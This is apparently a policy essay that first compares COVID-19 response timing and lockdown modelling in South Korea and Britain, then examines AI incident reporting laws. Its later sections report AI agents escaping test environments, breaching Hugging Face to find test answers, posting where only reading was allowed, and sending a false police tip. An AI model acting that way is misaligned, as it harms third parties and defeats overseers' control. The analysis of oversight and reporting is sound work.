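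South Korea confirmed its first COVID-19 case on 20 January 2020. On 27 January, when it had four cases, health officials met more than 20 medical companies and urged them to develop tests, promising quick approval. The first test received emergency approval on 4 February, eight days after the meeting. When doctors confirmed an infection in a member of a large church in Daegu on 18 February, officials could therefore begin testing large numbers of people. The government raised its alert to the highest level on 23 February and postponed the new school year.

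South Korea's daily cases peaked around the end of February and fell sharply in March, but Chen and colleagues' strictness score for the country rose steeply only between mid-March and 15 April. If a high score on an index of restrictions counts as the response, South Korea's response is dated after its first big outbreak had already begun to recede. That date is accurate for when restrictions became strict, but far too late for when the government started to respond.

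A broader index that counts testing and tracing, such as Oxford's containment and health index, only partly solves this problem. It records whether a testing policy exists and whom it covers, but not how many tests laboratories can process or how many contacts investigators reach each day. Those capacities were central to South Korea's response.

Chen and colleagues classify its use of card payments, camera footage and phone locations as highly intrusive, but the Stringency Index doesn't measure this intrusion.

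The change in South Korea's response between 2015 and 2020 is better evidence of learning than a comparison with Europe, because many features of the country stayed the same. It still isn't a controlled experiment, because the published genetic sequence of the virus helped every country develop tests, and the Daegu outbreak gave South Korea an unusually identifiable group to trace. The powers the government already had explain how it could use those opportunities quickly.

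### Britain has warnings but few tools

Britain also had early warning. On 2 January, an international alert service for health workers reported that WHO was in touch with Beijing about a mysterious viral illness, according to BBC News' *The private notes and secret documents that tell the inside story*. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry has published a 24 January government briefing on British preparedness and a 3 February statement from the government's epidemic modellers on how interventions might delay the spread of an outbreak in Britain. The government was therefore considering ways to slow the virus within days of finding its first cases on 31 January.

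It had much less capacity to contain them. Minutes from its scientific advisory group on 18 February record that Public Health England, the agency responsible for tracing contacts, could cope with five new cases a week, which meant isolating about 800 contacts. The agency thought it might be able to handle 50 cases a week, but with infections doubling every few days, even that would soon have been too few.

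Britain's experience of the 2009 influenza pandemic may not have been very useful. That pandemic turned out to be much milder than many people had feared. The inquiry's first report, published in 2024, concluded that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic because its plans concentrated on influenza. Those plans were mostly about managing an epidemic after it had spread. South Korea, by contrast, had recently faced a coronavirus and had seen what happened when it couldn't find and isolate cases quickly.

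The inquiry's second report, Hallett's *Module 2, 2A, 2B, 2C Report* (2025), found that all four governments of the United Kingdom failed to appreciate the scale of the threat in early 2020. According to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry* (2025), the inquiry found that "misleading assurances" from the health department and a widespread belief that Britain was well prepared made this failure worse. Ministers who wrongly believed they had the necessary tools had little reason to acquire them in February. The inquiry's findings are direct evidence of false confidence, which cross-country studies could only infer from governments' capacity.

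On 12 March the UK government stopped trying to test everyone with symptoms and trace their contacts, and concentrated testing on hospitals. It issued voluntary guidance on 16 March and imposed a mandatory lockdown a week later. The inquiry concluded that a lockdown was already unavoidable by the time ministers first considered one. It attributed this to what all four governments had done and failed to do, and criticised the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish governments for relying too much on London to lead.

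BBC News' *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* reports that the inquiry thought lockdown might have been avoided if voluntary distancing and household isolation had begun before 16 March. The inquiry also estimated that the final week of delay led to thousands of deaths. Whether lockdown could have been avoided depends on how closely people would have followed advice when they had seen few deaths, and on how many were already infected. Ministers didn't know how many people were infected when they were deciding whether to wait, because Britain couldn't test widely in February.

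## What a day of delay changed

While an outbreak grows unchecked, a delay of d days multiplies the number of infections by:

2^(d / T)

T is the doubling time in days. If T is 3 days, a government that waits a week faces about five times as many infections when it acts.

The effect of a day's delay depends heavily on the doubling time, T, and estimates of T for Britain in March 2020 differ. *COVID-19 UK Lockdown Forecasts and R0* (Dropkin, 2020) uses death records to estimate the early growth rate, which implies a doubling time of about 2.7 days. In a 2023 statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson put the doubling time at 3.7 to 4.2 days in mid-March.

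| Doubling time | Extra infections after one day's delay | Infections after a week's delay, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 days | 29% | 6.0 |
| 3 days | 26% | 5.0 |
| 3.7 days | 21% | 3.7 |
| 4.2 days | 18% | 3.2 |

The same multiple can apply to total infections in the wave. Suppose daily infections grow at rate g until they reach I on the day the government acts, then fall at rate s. Total infections are roughly I/g + I/s, so doubling I doubles the total. If daily infections double every 3 days before the government acts and halve every two weeks afterwards, more than four fifths of all infections come after it acts.

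This calculation assumes that growth would have continued at the same rate until the government acted, and that its measures would have worked equally well on any date. Growth can slow earlier because people become immune or see the news and stay at home. At the start of an outbreak, most cases may come from abroad, so the total rises with the number of infected arrivals instead of growing exponentially. People may also follow rules less closely before anyone nearby has died.

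### Earlier lockdowns and earlier peaks

Ma and colleagues compared 148 countries and found that those that took less time from their first reported case to a Stringency Index above 80 also took less time to reach their peak in daily new cases. Reaching a high index one day earlier was associated with a peak 0.65 days earlier (standard error 0.08), or 0.44 days earlier (standard error 0.08) when they counted from the government's first measure instead. Both regressions adjusted for region, the country's highest index and the period in which its government first acted.

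The trouble is that both intervals in each regression start on the same date. Let S be that date, H the date the index passed 80 and K the date of the peak. The regressions compare K − S with H − S. A country with an early S has a long interval to both events, even if the lockdown did nothing to the peak. If the three dates were completely unrelated, the slope would still be:

Var(S) / (Var(S) + Var(H))

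Among the 33 OECD countries with dates in Cross and colleagues' figures, the date of the first case had a variance of 307 and the date of the strictest restrictions had a variance of 102. Those variances would produce a slope of 0.75 even if policy had no effect. Ma and colleagues studied more countries and used a slightly different end event, and their adjustments should lower that figure, but their slope of 0.65 is still not good evidence that lockdowns brought the peak forward.

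The slope of 0.44 is harder to dismiss. When S is the date of the first measure, adjusting for the period of that measure removes much of the variation in S. If governments' first measures fell evenly within each period, the shared start would produce a slope of only about 0.2 to 0.3. Something else probably contributes, but it could be the epidemic, because where the virus took off late, governments locked down late and cases peaked late.

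The data also end on 1 May 2020, when cases were still rising in South and Central America, southern Asia and most of Africa. For countries in these regions, the recorded "peak" is just the day with the highest count before the data end, so K is nearly the same for all of them and K − S depends almost entirely on S. A better regression would use calendar dates and include the date of the first case as a separate variable. It would also predict the height of the peak, because an early peak can still be high.

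### Where the 23,000 deaths come from

In November 2025 the UK Covid-19 Inquiry said that a mandatory lockdown on or immediately after 16 March 2020, a week before the actual one, would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July. The number comes from Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021), in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*, who fitted a detailed model of transmission to each of England's seven health service regions. They then ran the model again with different lockdown dates:

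| Lockdown date | Estimated deaths by 1 July | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| A week earlier | 25,600 | 15,900 to 38,400 |
| Actual date | 48,600 | – |
| A week later | 132,800 | 91,900 to 180,700 |

The interval in the first row corresponds to roughly 10,000 to 33,000 fewer deaths.

Knock and colleagues had extensive data on England's epidemic, including daily deaths, hospital admissions, occupied beds, swab tests and antibodies in donated blood. Because they had no data on an earlier lockdown, their estimate of its effect rests on assumptions, mainly that the government's measures caused the fall in transmission and would have caused the same fall a week sooner.

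*Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues, 2022) used a much simpler method, so it is easier to see what drives its results. It divided confirmed cases in England between 3 March and 1 June into three phases. Daily new cases grew by about 21% a day at first, then by 6% a day under voluntary distancing, and then fell by about 4% a day under lockdown. In the paper's simulations, starting both voluntary distancing and lockdown a week earlier cut total cases by 74%.

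Simple arithmetic gives the same result. Moving everything a week earlier removes seven days of growth at a daily factor of 1.21. Since 1.21^7 is 3.8, cases fall to 1/3.8 of their actual number, a cut of 74%. The study uses elaborate methods to estimate the 1.21, and the rest follows from assuming that policy ended each phase.

Arnold and colleagues estimated 34,000 fewer deaths by 1 June, including 21,000 in hospitals. They assumed that deaths would fall in proportion to cases, an assumption they considered less reliable for care homes. Knock and colleagues modelled care homes separately and found that infections there kept rising after lockdown began, which may partly explain their lower figure.

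In February 2026, the director general of Britain's Office for Statistics Regulation objected to the inquiry summary's statement that modelling had "established" the reduction of 23,000. The letter, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, also corrected what the number meant, because Ferguson had confirmed that the model moved both the voluntary measures of 16 March and the lockdown a week earlier. The 23,000 is therefore an estimate for voluntary measures on 9 March followed by a lockdown on 16 March. Moving the lockdown alone would presumably have had a smaller effect.

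Ben Connah, the inquiry's secretary, accepted in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson* that "established" was too definite. The full report uses "estimated" and "could have". He maintained that the finding on timing stood because the inquiry had based it on all the evidence it heard, not on one model. The regulator had not questioned that finding.

Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson went further, arguing that the inquiry had passed off speculative modelling as historical fact, according to GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*. UnHerd (2025), a British opinion site, called it "simply not credible" that one extra week of lockdown could have nearly halved COVID-19 deaths, citing a meta-analysis which found that lockdowns reduced them by just over 3% on average.

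These two percentages measure different things. The 3% is an average that includes late lockdowns, and it may leave out what voluntary distancing and milder rules had already achieved. The 48% is the estimated effect of introducing all the spring measures earlier, while infections were multiplying. Both could be right. But if the 3% is roughly correct, it would be a mistake to credit the lockdown itself with most of the 23,000.

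### People who stayed at home before the order

This dispute depends mostly on whether infections were still rising on 23 March. Nobody was testing a random sample of the population at the time, so researchers have had to work that out afterwards.

Wood (2020), in *Inferring UK COVID-19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data*, worked backwards from deaths. The expected number of deaths on day t is:

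sum over d of F(t − d) × π(d)

Wood estimated how many people in the UK caught a fatal infection each day by finding the smooth curve that best reproduced the daily deaths, given the probability that a fatal infection takes a certain number of days to kill. The later estimate of these probabilities that Wood and co-workers adopted has a median of about 23 days. Wood concluded that fatal infections were probably already falling before the full UK lockdown. In Sweden, which never had a full lockdown, they began to fall only a day or two later than in the UK.

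A fall in infections can be temporary. An epidemic keeps shrinking only if its reproduction number, R (the average number of people each infected person infects), stays below 1. The published version of *Inferring UK COVID-19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data* calculates R from the same curve and concludes that the decline was probably not temporary.

A survey supports this. Researchers asked a random sample of people in England with antibodies when their symptoms had started. Based on the answers, *Was R < 1 before the English lockdowns?* (Wood and Wit, 2021) puts the peak in new infections about nine days before lockdown. Some people will have misremembered the date or mistaken a winter cold for COVID-19, but too few to explain the whole decline.

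Knock and colleagues had found the opposite, with R well above 1 in most regions until lockdown. To find out why, Wood and Wit rebuilt the Knock model. In the original, the transmission rate could change direction only at 12 dates, nearly all of them dates of government decisions. Wood and Wit allowed it to change direction at any time and corrected two assumptions about how quickly the disease progresses. With these changes, R was probably below 1 some days before the lockdown. They concluded that the model was not a sound basis for estimating how many people would have died with a different lockdown date.

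This is a serious objection to any estimate for the lockdown alone. Suppose infections had already peaked by 16 March and were halving every three weeks, and a lockdown would have made them halve every two weeks. Locking down that day instead of a week later would have reduced total infections after 16 March by about 9%. If infections had still been doubling every four days, the earlier lockdown would have reduced them by about 75%.

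The objection is weaker against the claim that delay did harm. All accounts agree that infections grew fast in early March and that something stopped the growth. Whatever it was, the wave would have been several times smaller if it had happened a week earlier. But a government can only bring forward its own advice and orders, and it had no control over when pictures from Italian hospitals appeared. To the extent that people stayed at home because of the news, the 23,000 estimate overstates what ministers could have changed.

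It may be impossible to separate the effects of England's successive measures. The government began a public information campaign on 4 March, told people with symptoms to isolate on 13 March, advised working from home on 16 March and closed schools and pubs on 20 March. Wood and Wit point out that each step began before the effect of the previous one could be seen.

Wood, Wit and colleagues (2024), in *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response*, extended the method to ten countries. Infections began to fall at the time of a national lockdown in only two cases, Belgium's first and Italy's second. They also explain why a fall in deaths after a lockdown proves little about whether the lockdown ended the wave. Governments lock down as a last resort, while deaths are still rising, and every wave ends eventually. They still think that lockdowns made infections fall faster. Sweden, and Switzerland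 after its first lockdown, had broader waves with several smaller peaks.

*Estimating time-dependent contact*, which models the Republic of Ireland and Northern Ireland, shows how much the benefit of acting earlier depends on what people are already doing. Starting a lockdown one or two weeks earlier substantially reduced hospital admissions in most scenarios. Starting the second lockdown a week earlier had no clear effect, and people had already been reducing their contacts before it began.

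### Why fast governments don't stand out more

Fast governments mostly don't stand out in international comparisons, although they should if each day of delay raised infections by a fifth or more. *How much does government's short-term response matter for explaining cross-country variation* (2024) analysed confirmed cases per million people in 84 countries up to 20 December 2020. It measured speed as the number of days from a country's first case until its score on 12 policies reached 39, which took 20 days on average, and strictness as the highest score before the outbreak, which it dated to the day cases reached one per million.

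Speed and strictness together accounted for 8.78% of the variation in cases. A score for the individualism of each country's culture accounted for slightly more, at 9.30%.

The government's early response accounted for only 8.78% of the variation, but more than half came from the calendar date and the number of days since the outbreak began, which mostly capture the rise in cumulative cases that every country experienced. Culture, geography, wealth and similar characteristics accounted for 34.2%. Excluding that shared rise, the early response accounted for about a fifth of the remaining variation.

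The share of variation that a factor explains also doesn't measure the size of its effect, as the article warns. If every government had closed its schools on 16 March, speed would explain none of the differences between countries, even if each day of delay had caused thousands of deaths. Most governments did impose strict measures within the same fortnight, so speed was unlikely to explain much.

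The estimated effect of a day's delay is also small. The article gives it as 0.004% more cases, but its model predicts the logarithm of cases, so a coefficient of 0.004 would mean about 0.4% more, or 13% for a month's delay. The coefficient was about ten times as large before adjusting for continent, wealth, age and culture. Cross and colleagues' estimate for rich countries, 3% a day, is between the adjusted and unadjusted estimates. All three daily estimates are far below the 18% to 29% in the growth table.

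A lag counted from the first case depends largely on when the virus arrived. The study also starts comparing cases only once a country has reached one per million, so if a government kept the virus below that level for two months, the comparison leaves out that success.

Governments also act faster when an outbreak is already severe. A government with overflowing hospitals may lock down within days and still record thousands of deaths, which makes speed look ineffective. The 84-country study reduces this problem by scoring strictness before the outbreak, but its measure of speed can still include decisions ministers made because cases were rising.

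Testing distorts the comparison in the other direction. A country with good laboratories detects its first case earlier and finds more cases overall, so it looks both slower to respond and harder hit. Counting deaths instead of cases would help, though countries also differ in which deaths they attribute to COVID-19.

The same measures worked better in some countries than in others. *Estimating and explaining cross-country variation in the effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions* (Banholzer, Feuerriegel and Vach, 2022) compared eight measures in 40 countries during the first wave. The measures prevented a larger share of infections than average in Switzerland, New Zealand and Iceland, and a smaller share in Singapore, South Africa and France. They tended to work better in countries that were richer or had more effective governments, and worse where many people worked informally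 or lived in large households. These associations don't show that the country characteristics caused the differences. The estimates also include any change in transmission that came from people changing their behaviour on their own.

Switzerland's measures were among the most effective in the study, but it introduced them late and had many cases. If capable governments tended to close schools later but their closures worked better, the two effects would partly cancel out in a table of delays and deaths.

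Peru, by contrast, announced a full lockdown nine days after its first case and was still among the worst-hit countries. *Containing COVID-19* (Koh, Alikhan and colleagues, 2020) attributes this to a thin social safety net and weak public institutions, which made it hard for people to comply. Street traders with no savings, for example, can't stay at home for long.

### The price of acting too early

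Some people think that praise for fast governments ignores the great harm that restrictions did. Wood and colleagues estimate that Britain's response could have saved at most about 3 million years of life, and that it cost at least £1 trillion. That is over £300,000 for each year of life saved, more than ten times what the health service normally pays for a year of life gained from a medicine. They also list lost schooling, delayed medical care and worse mental health, and argue that the economic damage may itself shorten lives.

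Some of that cost would have arisen whatever the government did, because people avoid shops and restaurants during an epidemic even without orders. More importantly, the comparison is between the whole response and doing very little, so it doesn't show that Britain should have started later. If a lockdown is coming anyway, its cost is a reason to start sooner, since in Arnold and colleagues' simulation, starting a week earlier shortened the lockdown from 69 days to 35 because cases had less far to fall.

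The case against acting quickly is much stronger when a government may not need the restriction for months, or at all. At least 14 governments closed their schools before their country had reported a case. Children lose as much teaching in a week of closure when the virus is absent as when it is widespread, but the closure prevents far fewer infections.

India, which locked down about ten days after its hundredth case, is a more troubling example. Wood and Wit cite a UNICEF estimate that disruption during the pandemic, particularly during the lockdown, led to about 150,000 extra child deaths and 60,000 extra stillbirths. The Indian government estimated that the lockdown prevented about 80,000 deaths. Both estimates are uncertain, and UNICEF's covers more than the lockdown. But a government that counts only infections would miss these child deaths and stillbirths.

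Arnold and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of how sure a government should be before it acts. If the threat is real, locking down a week earlier saves 34 days of lockdown. If it is a false alarm and the government takes a week to find out, it wastes 7 days. If we count only days under restriction and ignore deaths, acting early is worthwhile when the chance that the threat is real exceeds 7 / (7 + 34), or about 17%. If the government needs a month to discover its mistake, the threshold rises to about 47%. The second case may be more realistic, because governments seemed to copy their neighbours' restrictions more readily than their relaxations.

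Early suppression can also postpone infections instead of preventing them. Knock and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier lockdown might have led to a larger second wave in England unless the autumn restrictions had also come sooner. Wood and colleagues see signs of this in Portugal, Denmark and Eastern Europe. Postponing infections still helped, because the share of infected people in England who died fell from about 1.0% to 0.8% during the first wave, and vaccination began in December.

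### Which delays were expensive

The evidence best supports the narrow claim that delay did great harm when infections were growing quickly and people had not yet changed their behaviour. England was in this position in the first half of March, when each day of delay probably made the wave about a fifth larger. A day of delay in the following week added less, perhaps much less, because people were already staying at home.

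Starting sooner also seems to have mattered more than stopping later. Knock and colleagues estimated that extending the first lockdown by two weeks would have prevented about 8,300 deaths by December, well under half the number they estimated for starting it one week earlier. Both estimates come from a disputed model, but the difference between them follows from exponential growth and doesn't depend much on the disputed part.

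A government's first effective step can be milder than a lockdown. Hong Kong and Brunei restricted travel and gatherings early, closed schools, traced contacts, and never ordered a general lockdown in the spring. By 20 May Hong Kong had 1,055 confirmed cases and Brunei 141. Brunei's highest Stringency Index was 64, not much above Sweden's 58 in the data that Koh and colleagues used. Both places are small and had good contact tracing, so their results don't prove that the same approach would have worked in Britain or Italy, but they are a reason to consider how quickly a government acts separately from how severe its measures are.

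For studying deaths, the day people began meeting less would be a better end event than a national lockdown, and researchers could identify that day from phone records for many countries.

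## How governments would learn of a cross-border AI crisis

In early 2020, governments learned of the new virus from hospital notices, press reports and an alert that WHO sent to all its members. The laws on AI incidents don't provide for a similar alert to all governments. A government would probably first hear of a dangerous AI system from a victim, a journalist or the company that built it, and all three raised an alarm in 2026.

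### What developers must report

Several laws require AI developers to report serious incidents to the authorities. In the table below, frontier developers are companies that train the most capable AI models. High-risk systems are those used in sensitive areas such as law enforcement, employment or critical infrastructure.

| Rule | Who reports | What counts | To whom | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
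|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | Applies since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| EU code of practice | Providers that have signed it | Disruption of critical infrastructure | As above | 2 days | Voluntary, in use |
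| | | Serious cybersecurity breach | | 5 days | |
| | | Death | | 10 days | |
| | | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | | 15 days | |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | National authorities, or the AI Office in some cases | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Injury, death, catastrophic damage or certain deception by a model | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to law enforcement if the danger is imminent | In force since January 2026 |
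| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Same definition as California's | A state office | 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models. The duty to report to it has applied since 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*. Signing the code is voluntary, but the Commission accepts it as a way to show compliance with the act, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

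The code's deadlines run from the day a company becomes aware that its model was involved. A company that overlooks a breach for three months can still report it on time, much as a government can under the International Health Regulations. The first report must cover the dates, the harm, the victims, the chain of events, the model, the company's response and its recommendations to the authorities. The company can explain the cause later, but it must send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days after the incident is resolved.

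Article 73 has similar deadlines but is not yet in force. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a bank.lv page on the EU's draft guidelines, says it will start to apply on 2 December 2027 for most sensitive uses and on 2 August 2028 for safety components of regulated products. Until then, the only EU reporting duty in the table that is in force is the one for general-purpose models.

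California's definition of a reportable AI incident is narrow. Three of its four categories require actual harm (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

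New York's bill was broader in September 2025. It covered events that gave "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm, and a spokesman for the bill's author told SF Public Press that these could include some that hadn't yet led to harm. The act now uses exactly the same definition of an incident as California, and so does a law in Illinois.

Large frontier developers must also send California a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. These summaries might reveal a growing danger, but they arrive too slowly to serve as an alarm.

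### What governments must tell each other

None of these laws requires a government to warn the rest of the world. The European Commission's *Article 73* comes closest, because it requires national authorities to "immediately notify" the Commission of any serious incident. That notification follows the EU's product-safety procedure, which can also be used to warn other member states. But this duty won't apply for at least another year, and it covers high-risk systems, not a general-purpose model that causes trouble inside a laboratory.

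Sharing beyond the EU is optional. Arnold and Llerena point out that the AI Act allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with other countries once they have agreements to protect it. Under SB 53, California's attorney general and emergency office "may" pass incident reports to the federal government, according to the text on CounselStack. A summary of the law notes that it also exempts the reports from public-records requests, so a foreign government couldn't obtain them that way.

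In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents. This could matter a great deal because many of the most capable models come from those two countries. But an announcement does not provide the named officials on both sides, the agreement about what to report, or the practice that a working channel needs.

Cooperation between national AI institutes is further along. Institutes in several countries, including Britain and the United States, have worked together through an international network since November 2024, mainly on methods for testing models. Scientists who already know each other would be useful in a crisis, and Arnold and Llerena describe Britain's AI Security Institute as a possible source of trusted expertise for American policymakers. But joint testing doesn't oblige the institutes to tell each other about incidents.

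The OECD runs a public monitor of AI incidents, which works as a record but can't give the first warning. For example, its entry on Anthropic's security breaches, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), summarises incidents that the company had already disclosed. The record helps researchers compare incidents. According to the law firm Freshfields, the EU tries to align its own incident monitoring with the OECD's framework where possible.

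### The agents that left their test environments

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks by itself, using tools such as a web browser. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could find and exploit security flaws. The test environment was supposed to keep the agents off the open internet, but they got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test.

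OpenAI (2026) disclosed this on 21 July and said that all the evidence suggested the models were pursuing a narrow testing goal. Two days later Anthropic, a rival developer, began checking its own tests, and it found three earlier incidents. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's August technical report and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

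| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | The earliest of Anthropic's three incidents |
| 26 May | OpenAI's agents have reached the internet without permission; an internal team notices some of this activity around the same time |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have compromised an internal service, and takes it offline |
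| 7 July | Security tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity on its own network |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the activity with the intrusion and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 24 July | Anthropic has identified all three of its incidents |
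| 27 July | Anthropic notifies the affected organisations |
| 30 July | Anthropic tells the public |
| 2 August | The Commission gains powers to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models |
| 14 October | Euronews reports that the AI Office has sent both companies requests for information |
| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that formal investigations could open within weeks |

Hugging Face, the victim of the breach, raised the first public alarm in its disclosure of 16 July. It knew that an AI agent was responsible but not which model the agent ran on, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). A government that read the disclosure would have known that something unusual had happened, but not which company could stop it.

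OpenAI's public disclosure came 2 days after the detection on 19 July, 13 days after the agents' return to the internet on 8 July, 24 days after the monitoring alert, and 56 days after 26 May. The 2-day figure is the fairest measure of how quickly OpenAI spoke up once it had begun to investigate the July activity. The longer figures are more useful for judging how much warning was available. OpenAI itself concluded that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

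Most of these dates come from the companies, and outsiders have checked only part of the record. OpenAI let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, study its agents' behaviour, but only for 26 June to 13 July, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. That period excludes both the signs in May and the detection on 19 July. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had investigated and fixed the problem.

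Anthropic's incidents had a different cause, a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner that left an internet connection open when the models had been told there was none. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into real systems, affecting three organisations. The two organisations Anthropic could reach hadn't noticed the break-ins.

The next table divides the delay into stages. Where a source gives only the month, the table gives the shortest and longest possible lag.

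| Stage | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic's earliest incident |
|---|---|---|
| Start of intrusion to detection by the developer | 8 days | 85 to 114 days |
| Detection to telling the victim | 1 day | 3 days |
| Detection to public disclosure | 2 days | 6 days |
| Public disclosure to the Commission's request for information | 72 to 85 days | 63 to 76 days |
| Public disclosure to a formal EU investigation | More than 136 days | More than 127 days |

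The lags in the last row are minimums, because no formal investigation had opened by 4 December. For most of the time between Anthropic's earliest incident and its disclosure, nobody knew there was anything to report, so a stricter deadline would have saved a few days at most. Anthropic started looking only because OpenAI had published its disclosure, which suggests that one company's disclosure can prompt others to look too.

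### Three months to a formal question

Some of the Commission's seemingly long delay has an innocent explanation. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August, so it couldn't have used them in the first 12 days after OpenAI's disclosure. It sent its requests for information 60 to 73 days after 2 August. In the meantime, the AI Office had documents that the companies had volunteered. It sent the requests after judging those documents insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews report.

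Still, in October the Commission wanted to know, among other things, whether the breaches had affected any organisations based in the EU (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). In a fast-moving crisis, a government would need that answer on the first day. In early December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. Formal proceedings could begin that month or slip to January, and lead to fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales.

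It isn't clear whether the AI Act covers these events, because the act exempts research and the breaches happened during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same question. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

If the code's five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches applied, OpenAI would have had until 25 July, five days after it linked its models to the intrusion. It went public well before then. Anthropic would have had until 29 July and went public on 30 July, though it may have sent the AI Office a confidential report sooner.

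The Commission did receive a report about another incident. In May, thousands of OpenAI's agents posted about 18,000 messages on a website run by German software developers that they were only permitted to read. A news report revealed this on 4 September, between 96 and 126 days after it happened. Three days later, a Commission spokesman said it had an incident report from OpenAI and was in close contact with the company, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). He didn't say when the report had arrived, so we don't know how long after the incident the Commission received it. Researchers would most want that date, but reporting laws don't generally require anyone to publish it.

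California's law produced no report on the Hugging Face breach. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state's emergency office, told a hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold". Arnold and Llerena had been more tentative in July. They thought the agents might have used deception, and that the test wasn't designed to elicit an attack on a real company. But they doubted that a breach with little financial damage and no injuries demonstrated a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

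Their broader objection is that companies often can't tell whether an incident meets such conditions until someone has investigated it, and reports are meant to prompt that investigation. I find this persuasive, especially for models still in testing, which may be more capable than any on sale and run with fewer safeguards.

Under a broad duty to report, an agency that received every odd test result might overlook the important one, and developers might test less if testing created more paperwork. California's emergency office told Mission Local that SB 53 isn't meant to make AI companies report every security breach. To address these problems, Arnold and Llerena would keep the first report short and let companies combine less urgent incidents in periodic reports.

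### A false tip in Philadelphia

In July 2026 one of Anthropic's Claude models sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune reported in October that Anthropic took about two months to detect this and report it to the police, who called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic described the incident publicly on 9 October, 70 to 100 days after it happened.

The website marked the tip as spam, so the direct harm was small. But the police had received the tip in July and didn't know an AI model had written it. Only the developer's logs could easily show where it had come from. A government can hold evidence of an AI incident for weeks without recognising it, as doctors did with stored samples that later tested positive for the coronavirus.

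These dates come from minor incidents and may be a poor guide to a severe one. People would notice a failing power grid within minutes. They might take much longer to work out that an AI system had caused it, and longer still to find out whether the same system was running in other countries.

### Plans for an emergency

In 2025, RAND, an American research organisation, published work on preparing for a loss of control over AI, where people can no longer adequately constrain a system. The work covered how to detect such an incident, escalate it to people with the authority to act, and contain it.

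The summer's events show why escalation needs its own plan. On 27 June, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents in a security test. But when the company restarted its tests on 7 July, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know how significant the agents' communication with each other was. An internal team had seen signs of the same behaviour in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI has since said it is centralising its incident response.

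Governments have also begun to plan, though mostly by proposing new rules. On 23 July two members of the US Congress, one from each party, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the act would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered it.

The bill's reporting duty is much weaker than its shutdown power, yet a secretary can't order a shutdown in time if nobody has to report that something is wrong. The duty covers a short list of events, such as ten or more deaths, $100 million in damage or a loss of control, and only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill's sponsors cited the Hugging Face breach as an example of the danger, but that breach began in a structured test, so the bill might not have required OpenAI to report it. The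 draft is dated 13 July, before the breach was public, which probably explains the mismatch.

California may close part of this gap sooner. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (The Next Web) reports that OpenAI asked for stronger rules after the breach. On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). Two months later, the state released its next steps towards mandatory standards and oversight (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). These are plans for regulating developers, and neither announcement created a way to warn other countries.

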